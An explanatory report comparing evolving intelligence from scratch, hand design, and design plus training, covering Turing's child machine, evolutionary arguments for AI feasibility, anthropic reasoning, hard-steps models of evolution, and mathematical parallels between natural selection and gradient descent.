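# Evolving intelligence from scratch compared with designing an architecture and letting training fill the gaps

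## Three ways to get an intelligent machine

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without help from an existing intelligence, and it did so without any understanding of what a mind is. Engineers who want to build intelligent machines can take three approaches. They can run variation and selection on a computer until something intelligent emerges. They can work out what minds do and write it as a program. Or they can build a system that learns, so that learning supplies what nobody knows how to write.

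R. B. MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, thought it backwards that something could be made well by a process that didn't know how. He complained in 1868 that, if Darwin was right, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, accepts this description and pairs it with the mathematician Alan Turing's idea that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

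*Evolving from scratch* means running variation and selection on a computer, starting from something very simple rather than a designed mind. An experimenter might fill a computer's memory with short programs that only copy themselves, let the copying go wrong now and then, and wait. *Hand design* means that people write the system's rules, knowledge and mechanisms themselves. According to *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), computer vision began this way, but decades of trying to program sight directly did not work well. *Design plus training* means that people choose a learning system's layout, objective and data, and an automatic process then produces its abilities. The language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example.

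These approaches overlap. Computer vision went through a long middle period in which researchers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and left a learning algorithm to decide how to use them. They didn't have the data and computing power to learn the whole system until about 2012. Clune also divides the field differently, calling most machine learning "manual" because people still invent the building blocks one at a time and will someday have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Most of what Clune calls manual is what this report calls design plus training. Clune instead favours an algorithm that learns the building blocks too, along with the environments to learn in.

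### How natural selection works

Natural selection has few requirements. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), some kinds leave more offspring than others in a given environment (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects how many descendants they leave (inheritance). As long as all three hold, the population will change. In the textbook example from *Natural Selection*, birds tend to eat green beetles, so brown beetles survive to breed more often. Their young are also brown, so brown becomes more common without any beetle or bird intending it.

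The three principles don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture. The principles don't require a struggle over scarce food either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster. This generality makes evolution on a computer conceivable, because programs that copy themselves imperfectly and at different speeds meet all three conditions.

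Lewontin's simplest example of evolution involves no organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, which can carry genetic information, into a test tube with RNA's four building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutants were copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If a mixture starts with equal amounts of the two, after an hour with the chemical it will contain about 40,000 mutants for every original, as long as the ingredients last.

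So selection can be fast, but here it improved the ability to get copied by one enzyme in one tube, because nothing else made a difference. Selection favours intelligence only where intelligence leads to more copies. On a computer, the experimenter can replace survival with a *fitness function*, a score that determines which candidates are copied. The experimenter then has to write a score that picks out the first faint steps towards intelligence, and it is far from obvious what that score would be.

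Clune calls evolution an existence proof and the only approach certain to work, because it has already produced intelligence, but grants that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation" in nature. The evolutionary argument for AI depends mainly on whether engineers can be equally certain that their own version would work.

### Networks, weights and gradient descent

The design-and-training approach mostly uses neural networks. A neural network is a large formula made of many small parts, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each part multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, usually applies a simple fixed nonlinear function to the total, and passes it on. Engineers choose the *architecture*, which is the fixed layout of the parts, including how many there are, how they are arranged in layers and which feed into which. Training then sets the weights. The transformer,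 the architecture behind most language models, can have many billions of weights.

Two are enough to show how training works. In Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, the task is to predict how many miles a car travels on a gallon of fuel from how heavy it is. The data are seven cars, the lightest at 2,370 pounds and 24 miles per gallon, the heaviest at 4,420 pounds and 14. The model is a straight line:

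prediction = w × (heaviness in thousands of pounds) + b

Google calls *w* the weight and *b* the bias, but both are weights in the wider sense, since training sets both. The architecture is the decision to use a straight line, which rules out any curve before training on the car data begins. This is a simple case of *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

The worked figures in *Linear regression* begin with *w* and *b* at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for everything. To measure how wrong this is, take the error for each car, square it, and average the squares. The result, the *loss*, is 303.71. The next step uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each number moved slightly. For *w* the slope is the average of 2 × heaviness × (prediction − actual), which comes to −119.7. For *b* it is the average of 2 × (prediction − actual),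 or −34.3. Both slopes are negative, so raising either number will lower the loss, and *w* has the stronger effect. *Gradient descent* moves each number a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01:

new w = 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) ≈ 1.20

new b = 0 − 0.01 × (−34.3) ≈ 0.34

The loss falls to 170.84. The procedure then calculates the slopes at the new position and takes another step. After five steps, *w* is 3.40, *b* is 1.01 and the loss is 42.17.

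The *w* in those numbers is positive, which would mean that heavier cars go further on a gallon, but the data show the opposite. The best straight line through these seven cars has *w* at about −4.6 and *b* at about 33.6. The early steps pushed *w* up because every prediction was far too low, and raising *w* was the quickest way to raise them all. At this step size, *w* stays positive for more than a thousand steps before it turns negative. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current position, so, like selection, it can't look ahead. A half-trained model's score can improve steadily while the model still has a basic relationship backwards.

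The loss for a straight line forms a single bowl, so stepping downhill will end up near the bottom if the steps are small enough. Engineers train large networks with the same loop, but without that guarantee. This is practical because *backpropagation* computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the network, instead of testing each weight separately.

Each prediction about a car takes one multiplication and one addition. A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, so each prediction takes 2 FLOP, and predictions for all seven cars take 14. *FLOP/s* is the number of these operations a computer performs per second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day. People usually compare numbers this large in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so 10^20 is three orders of magnitude more than 10^17. Estimates of the computation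 needed to rerun evolution are so uncertain that a factor of two hardly matters, but an error of ten orders of magnitude could change the conclusion.

### Turing's child machine

The mixed route is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is best known for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Near the end, Turing considered how to write a program that could play the game satisfactorily. He guessed that it would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write it by hand if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method and went on to look for one.

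An adult mind, he reasoned, is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and whatever other experience it has had. Why not program only the initial state? He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so within a programmer's reach. Education would do the rest. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing spelled out the parallel with evolution:

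- the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material;
- changes to the child machine correspond to mutations;
- the judgment of the experimenter corresponds to natural selection.

A single machine learns from its teacher, and the experimenter revises the design from one machine to the next. The first process takes place inside the second, much as learning within a lifetime takes place inside evolution.

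Turing hoped that his outer process would be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to tell sooner which machine is better. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because if he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that would help.

Turing offered these reasons as hopes, having admitted at the start of the discussion that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His second reason, that insight will speed things up, fits poorly with his remark a few pages later that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, because such an experimenter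 will have trouble tracing a weakness to its cause. Turing expected this ignorance to be worst in the later education of a machine whose design was already well tried, which leaves some room for diagnosis early on but doesn't remove the difficulty.

Turing's remarks on teaching have held up better. He noted that if a pupil is taught only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. He wanted other channels as well, such as orders in a symbolic language. The same limit applies to any search that gets back one score per attempt. In the car example the score is 303.71, which isn't enough to tell which way to move *w* or *b*. The slopes show the direction for each weight, so a network with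 a billion weights has a billion slopes.

Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference programmed in from the start.

### The route in use now

Today's leading systems come from design plus training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists what people at an AI company decide: the basic architecture, usually some variant of the transformer, the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. The mechanisms that do the thinking emerge from these, and Amodei says that developers understand them poorly. Borrowing a colleague's phrase, he calls such systems "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model first trains on a mixture of internet text, other datasets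 and material generated by other models, and then trains further to become an assistant that behaves according to a written statement of values. Nobody wrote rules telling the next version how to formalize proofs, but it put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal, computer-checkable language in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). People still choose the architecture and data by hand, and researchers try one design after another and keep what works, much like Turing's outer process.

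The success of one route leaves open whether the others could work and whether this one owes anything to evolution. The evidence on those questions includes philosophical arguments about what the existence of human minds proves, and the fossil record, which bears on how lucky evolution had to be. Mathematicians have compared selection with gradient descent directly. Others have asked what in a trained network corresponds to a genome, a brain or a lifetime, and how many FLOP it would take to rerun evolution. Some experiments start evolution from random or very simple programs, and others compare evolutionary search with gradient training on the same task. Trained systems also provide evidence, because they have abilities and faults that nobody designed into them. Some forecasts based on evolution and the brain are now old enough to check against what happened.

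## The argument that engineers can repeat what evolution did

Engineers and philosophers have argued in various forms for half a century that, since evolution made human minds without any understanding, people who understand at least something about minds ought to be able to make one too. Most of the dispute is about whether a single success on a single planet can show how difficult the task is.

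### Moravec's and Chalmers's versions

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave an early version of this argument. Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, thought that technology and biological evolution advance in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines. In both, the number of candidates that must be examined to find the best assembly grows exponentially with the number of parts. Working in stages greatly reduces that number. If each part comes in ten kinds, an assembly of twelve parts has 10^12 versions, but four subassemblies of three parts have only 4,000 between them, plus the work of joining them up. Evolution built atoms into cells and cells into animals in stages like these, and Moravec concluded that nothing it has produced can be impossibly difficult to design.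 He drew a comparison with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and which people had far surpassed a few decades after the first aeroplanes.

Moravec also argued in the other direction that if our technology can't build a device, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature. Taken literally, this was already false, because plants feed, repair and copy themselves in the wild, which no machine of the 1970s could do.

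John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", seems to have been one of Moravec's first critics. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file under McCarthy's initials, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also objects to choosing neural nets on the grounds that animals have them. Animal brains had to evolve, and evolution may be unable to reach some good designs. If so, animal brains show that one kind of solution exists but are little evidence about which kind is easiest.

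In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, then we can produce artificial intelligence before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and he allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent it. He supported the second premise by arguing that we have foresight and evolution did not, so we should be much faster.

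Chalmers considered the objections that evolution might have needed outside help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To block them, he added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must deny the first premise, that evolution produced intelligence in this way. This makes the argument's structure clearer, but it moves the problem of luck into the first premise without solving it. Even an extremely improbable event breaks no law of nature. If "nonmiraculously" also rules out great luck, the first premise needs evidence about how lucky evolution was, and the existence of human beings doesn't provide it.

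### Two arguments with a shared premise

The claim that engineers can match evolution's result is different from the claim that they can rerun its method. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the two. What they call the argument from problem difficulty runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
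3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

This argument treats evolution as evidence about the space of possible designs. If a blind search found an intelligent design without extraordinary luck, such designs can't be extremely rare or hard to find. Engineers don't have to simulate evolution to look for one and can use any method, including designing the system by hand or combining design with training.

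The weak point is premise 3, which needs support for the claim that engineers are good enough at finding designs. Shulman and Bostrom note that this support must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much confidence in AI researchers can also make the argument pointless, because someone who expects them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution would not need evolution as evidence.

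The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as went into our own evolution. Running variation and selection on such computers should then produce some of what evolution produced, including human-level intelligence. This version requires no special ingenuity, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the computation it needs would be out of reach even after a century of steady hardware progress, unless engineers could make the search vastly more efficient.

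Rejecting the hardware premise undermines the argument for rerunning evolution but doesn't affect the argument from problem difficulty. An objection to premise 2 threatens both arguments. If evolution produces intelligence on only a tiny fraction of planets, an engineer who reran it faithfully would have to simulate a huge number of planets to expect one success.

### The observation selection effect

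Premise 2 looks almost too obvious to state. Evolution had one planet, as far as anyone can see, and it succeeded. But nobody could have observed the failures. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities:

- *Non-hard Intelligence*: a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence.
- *Hard Intelligence*: workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 gets there.

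In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past, including ours, will find that evolution produced it. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only places that produced observers are observed from within.

Shulman's slide set *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins navigate by sound, so we can sensibly infer that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would probably find no animals that use it. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because people could have existed on a planet without sonar but would always find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, however hard it was to evolve.

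How much the bias should change our estimate depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce this question with a case they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

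Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Suppose that group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, your chance was 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

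(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is already 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people who could be you. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails each have a probability of 50%.

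| Odds of heads to tails | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the room number | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| After you find it is 1–10 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The assumptions disagree because SSA depends on the share of observers who are in your position, while SIA depends on the number. Ten people occupy the first ten rooms whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the odds stay even under SIA. Those ten people are all the observers there are after heads, but only one in a hundred after tails, so SSA strongly favours heads.

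The same reasoning applies if planets replace the rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, 100% of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. Under SSA, our having evolved is therefore no evidence for either hypothesis. Under SIA, it strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. A person who began undecided should then consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Even if biologists had evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it under SIA would still be 10^976 to 1.

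Shulman and Bostrom agree that the evolutionary argument is on firm footing for anyone who accepts SIA, but they add some qualifications. We arrived late in our planet's history and see no sign of aliens, so SIA favours intelligence that is somewhat difficult to evolve over intelligence that appears early and everywhere. SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If you give any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to certainty before you have made any astronomical observations. A rule that can do this is a shaky basis for a conclusion about engineering. SSA has a different problem, which is that its answer can depend on the reference class someone chooses. In the coin toss, a class made up only of people who know that they are in the first ten rooms would leave the probability of heads at 50%.

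For anyone who reasons with SSA, the rest of the natural record still counts as evidence. Our existence guarantees only that everything needed to produce us happened once, not that anything happened twice or at any particular time.

### Intelligence in other animals

Moravec's favoured case for premise 2 comes from animals that became clever separately from us. Octopuses, which are molluscs, are the most distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. The octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet, and the optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so the eye has no blind spot. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl with a cork. It probes the bowl and retreats to its den several times, then comes out and pulls at the cork with one arm while holding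 the bowl with three others.

Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated about 100 million years ago. Moravec reported that elephants wearing bells learned to stuff them with mud before raiding banana plantations at night. He also made a more speculative suggestion, which the commenter on his earlier draft called "far out", that sperm whales and giant squid might be waging an intelligent conflict.

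Shulman and Bostrom argue that the abilities of animals such as crows and elephants escape the selection effect, because human existence didn't require these animals. Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times from the same wormlike ancestor. This is strong evidence against any theory that it took extraordinary luck to get from the first simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's or an elephant's. Each such theory we rule out should also lower our confidence in Hard Intelligence, since that hypothesis is the sum of the particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve.

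All these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and evolving this kind of nervous system may still have required great luck. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in different forms, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. Or the kind of intelligence found in octopuses and crows may not lead to general intelligence, just as the methods of a chess program that can beat any human are of little use for anything else.

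Research on bird brains helps show how much of their intelligence birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor and how much evolved separately. The two groups last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, and their forebrains have since evolved very differently. Yet crows and parrots, with brains of between 1 and 25 grams, perform about as well on cognitive tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. Some of the features that seem to support complex thought in birds evolved independently of their mammalian counterparts, including a region that functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

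The wiring also shows convergence, though within limits. Anatomists used to see only clusters of cells in the bird forebrain, where mammals have a layered cortex. *Conscious birds* describes how researchers traced connections and used polarised light to image the direction of individual nerve fibres. They found layers, columns and repeated circuits much like a mammal's, but only in areas that handle the senses. Comparisons of development and gene activity summarised in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* indicate that birds, reptiles and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, but that their excitatory neurons have diverged.

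These results count against the idea that mammals happened to evolve the only forebrain design that works, since crows manage without a mammal's cortex. But the inhibitory cells seem to come from a common ancestor, and luck could still have played a part in how that ancestor evolved them. Biologists also still dispute which forebrain regions correspond across the groups, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* shows, so their view of which features were inherited and which evolved separately may change.

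Among living species, only humans have gone from intelligence like that of a crow or chimpanzee to a technological civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this is ambiguous evidence about how difficult the step was, because humans drove every other hominid to extinction and occupied the niche. If the first species to build a civilisation usually prevents a second, its descendants will find themselves alone however easy the step was.

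### Carter's hard steps

The dates in the fossil record offer evidence about stretches of evolution that happened only once. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time human beings took to appear is close to the total time the Earth can support them. Evolution took over four billion years to produce humans, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star, so the closeness of the two times needs an explanation.

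Carter considered three cases. If intelligence typically evolves in far less time than a planet has, we should have appeared much earlier. If the typical time matches the planet's lifetime, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If the typical time is far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, but the few that do must produce it before time runs out, and probably towards the end. Carter preferred this last case, in which intelligent life like us is very rare.

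He modelled the delay as a series of *hard steps*, each so unlikely that its average waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. The steps must happen in order, and once one is complete, the next has a constant chance of happening each year. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated a consequence of this model with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with average picking times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about attempts in which all five open in time. In one such attempt, the locks took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took much less time than the others, but the three hard ones took similar times, although one is a hundred times harder than another. In a successful attempt, a lock with an average picking time of a million years would take about as long as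 these three.

So the dates contain almost no information about how hard a hard step is. They do limit how many there were. Among the rare planets that complete *n* hard steps within a habitable lifetime *T*, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the last one falls on average at

*n* × *T* / (*n* + 1).

On average, a single hard step comes halfway through the Earth's habitable lifetime, and the last of four comes four-fifths of the way through, which is about where we are. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, so he arrived at only one or two hard steps. Later estimates of the habitable lifetime are shorter and allow for more.

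If evolution must pass *n* hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes by a given fraction *f* of its lifetime is *f* to the power *n*. With *f* at 0.8 and seven hard steps, the chance is 0.8^7, or 21%, which is Hanson's figure. With twenty steps it would be about 1%, and with hundreds it would be negligible. The model therefore rules out luck having sped up our evolution continuously over billions of years. It also makes more than one hard step very unlikely in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But one hard step is enough for Hard Intelligence, because that step can be arbitrarily improbable.

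### Rare events or a slow planet

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's reasoning into a statistical model. They fixed the number of transitions and used the dates to estimate the average wait for each. Their fullest version has four transitions: the origin of life about 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) about 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence at roughly the present. They began with almost no assumptions about the waits, spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years.

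They then compared each combination of waits with the actual dates, correcting for the selection effect. The correction divides the probability of the dates by the probability that all four transitions would occur before the planet became uninhabitable, because observers exist only on planets where that happened. Long waits would look very improbable without the correction, but with it, the probability of the dates levels off above zero however long the waits become. The record can therefore rule out waits that are much too short, but not waits that are extremely long.

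Before they considered the dates, they put an 18% probability on an Earth-like planet having a better than 1% chance of completing all four transitions in time. Afterwards they put it at 0.03%. They also put a probability of about 89% on the chance being less than one in 10^24, so low that we might be the only intelligent life in the observable universe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that these numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates fit a long wait and an extremely long wait equally well, so the probability given to extreme waits depends largely on the upper limit chosen. With a limit of 10 billion years for each transition, they would have found a 50% probability that the chance of intelligent life is above 1%. They regard that limit as unreasonably strict, because some transitions may have needed a precise combination of rare events that selection could not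 build up piece by piece. Human language could be an example if it required several genetic variants that were useless until they came together. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually, like the eye, with selection favoring each stage, and the fossil dates can't be used to tell which view is right.

The analysis also assumes that each transition has a constant chance of happening per year once the one before it is complete. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption with geological evidence. Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late because the planet became suitable for them late. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason for such a delay if intelligence were easy to evolve, but they reply that Earth historians can think of many. People need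 at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history to date had passed. Open fires need about 88% of today's level.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same steps and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestor of plants and algae acquired its photosynthetic machinery by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no palaeontologist would recognise what they were. In other cases, the first lineage to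 take a step may have prevented others from following by filling the available niche or changing the environment.

Mills and colleagues review existing evidence and offer an alternative explanation, and they say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. But they have removed its main appeal, because a late arrival no longer has to be improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they assumed that land vertebrates and intelligence were impossible until oxygen levels rose, fast transitions became more plausible, but their analysis still ended with over 60% probability on chances below one in 10^12. That result depends on their broad starting assumptions, which someone with more initial confidence in evolution has no reason to adopt.

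A compromise came from an Earth scientist who has long worked on the model. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that important steps took a long time to have their full effect. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, for example. He adds these delays, during which the next step can't happen, to the formula for the average date of the last step:

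(*n* × *T* + total delay) / (*n* + 1).

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and no delay, the date when humans emerged fits four hard steps. With a delay of 1.5 billion years, it fits between two and three. Watson argues that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and so counts the emergence of humans as a hard step.

The oxygen record explains why there were no people 600 million years ago, but it leaves this point open, because the air had been breathable for some 400 million years before our species appeared. Something else may have held intelligence back, evolution may have needed that long, or the last step may have been improbable. Mills and colleagues answer that the last step may be smaller than it looks, since tool use, problem solving and social learning all have precursors in other animals. They and Watson agree on a test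 for the earlier steps. If oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life turn out to be common on planets around other stars, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was probably not a hard step. We will learn less from telescopes about the step from ape to human.

### What an engineer can infer

For an engineer, where the improbable steps in evolution occurred matters more than how many there were. Shulman observes that an AI researcher doesn't need to invent multicellular life, because computers already exist. An improbable origin of life or of complex cells would make aliens scarce without making artificial intelligence any harder to build. But engineers might have to reproduce any luck involved in the design of neurons or in whatever separates us from other apes.

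Evidence from the timing of evolution cannot rule out one way that human-level intelligence could be rare. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few are of a kind that can evolve into human-level brains. The first kind to appear takes over every niche and excludes the rest. Most planets would then be stuck with an unsuitable design, and the fossil record on the lucky ones would show no unusual delay. Engineers can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can, so this problem is less serious for them, provided they recognise that the design is bad.

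Human minds prove that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence, even if this happened on only one planet in 10^1000. Putting an upper bound on the difficulty also requires assuming that evolution would succeed again without extraordinary luck, at least from the first nervous systems onwards. Convergent evolution supports this assumption up to the level of intelligence seen in crows and elephants. For the last step, to human intelligence, the support comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA) or from a judgment that the step was gradual.

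The argument also depends on engineers being able to search for designs at least as well as evolution did. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of people outdoing evolution, and he credits human advantages such as theory, planning and foresight. Supersonic flight and fission relied on well-developed physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of minds, and engineers who train networks rely largely on an automatic search, as evolution did. How much evolution's success should encourage them depends partly on how their search compares with natural selection.

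## Natural selection and gradient descent compared mathematically

One equation biologists use to describe how selection changes a population has nearly the same form as a step of gradient descent, and under simple conditions the two processes move in the same direction. They differ much more in how they find the slope and how much work that takes.

### Lande's equation

The biologist Russell Lande's equation predicts how the average traits of a population change in one generation. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, writes it as

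Δz̄ = **G**β

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average. The *selection gradient* β lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. **G** is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable difference the population has in each trait, and covariances, which measure how far two traits are inherited together.

Take an invented population of birds in which beak length and beak depth each have a genetic variance of 2 (in square millimetres) and a covariance of 1.5. Selection favours longer beaks, with a slope of 0.3 per millimetre, and slightly shallower ones, with a slope of −0.1. The equation gives

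change in length = 2 × 0.3 + 1.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 mm

change in depth = 1.5 × 0.3 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.25 mm

Beaks get deeper although selection favours shallow ones, because the genes that lengthen a beak also tend to deepen it. Ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of 2 would have changed length by 0.6 and depth by −0.2. The population still moves uphill in fitness, but **G** shifts its path towards the directions in which it already varies. Engineers do something similar, called *preconditioning*, when they multiply a gradient by a table of numbers before taking a step.

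If a population has no heritable variation, **G** is zero and selection cannot change its average traits, however steep the fitness gradient. In a related result, *Information Geometry (Part 16)* (Baez, 2017) shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness.

The equation assumes an infinite sexual population whose traits depend on very many genes of tiny effect, according to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*. The same paper notes that in wild populations the predicted evolution often doesn't happen or goes the opposite way, because the traits are linked to others that nobody measured. Selection also changes the genetic variance, so predicting more than one generation ahead formally requires knowing the effect and frequency of each gene, as *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* explains. The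 usual workaround is to assume infinitely many genes, which is convenient but unrealistic.

On a longer timescale, selection can resemble a more sophisticated optimizer. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, considered an infinite population with normally distributed traits near a smooth peak. In one dimension, if the initial variance is *V*, the slope is *g* and the curvature is *C*, selection for a time *t* moves the average by

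*g* / (1/(*tV*) + *C*)

With *g* = 8, *C* = 4 and *V* = 1, the peak is 2 units away. The average has moved 1.6 units at *t* = 1 and 1.95 at *t* = 10. Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope, would move the full 2 units in one step. But selection only changes the proportions of existing variants, and it reduces that variation as it acts. Otwinowski and LaMont call random mutation a very inefficient way to replace lost variation, because few mutations are in a useful direction.

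### Random mutation as noisy gradient descent

The resemblance holds even without a population. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a single neural network that changes by trial and error. At each step, the procedure adds a small random number to every weight. It always keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger.

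A single weight shows why this follows the slope. Suppose the loss rises with the weight at slope *g*, and mutations have average size zero and variance σ². If the procedure kept every mutation, the weight would wander without going anywhere on average. It keeps all the downward mutations, but rejects an upward mutation of size ε with probability of about *kg*ε, where *k* sets how strict the test is. Each upward mutation therefore contributes *kg*ε² less than it would have. The average of ε² is σ², and half of all mutations are upward, so the average move is

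−(*k*σ²/2) × *g*

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *k*σ²/2, plus random noise. If the procedure accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average move still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

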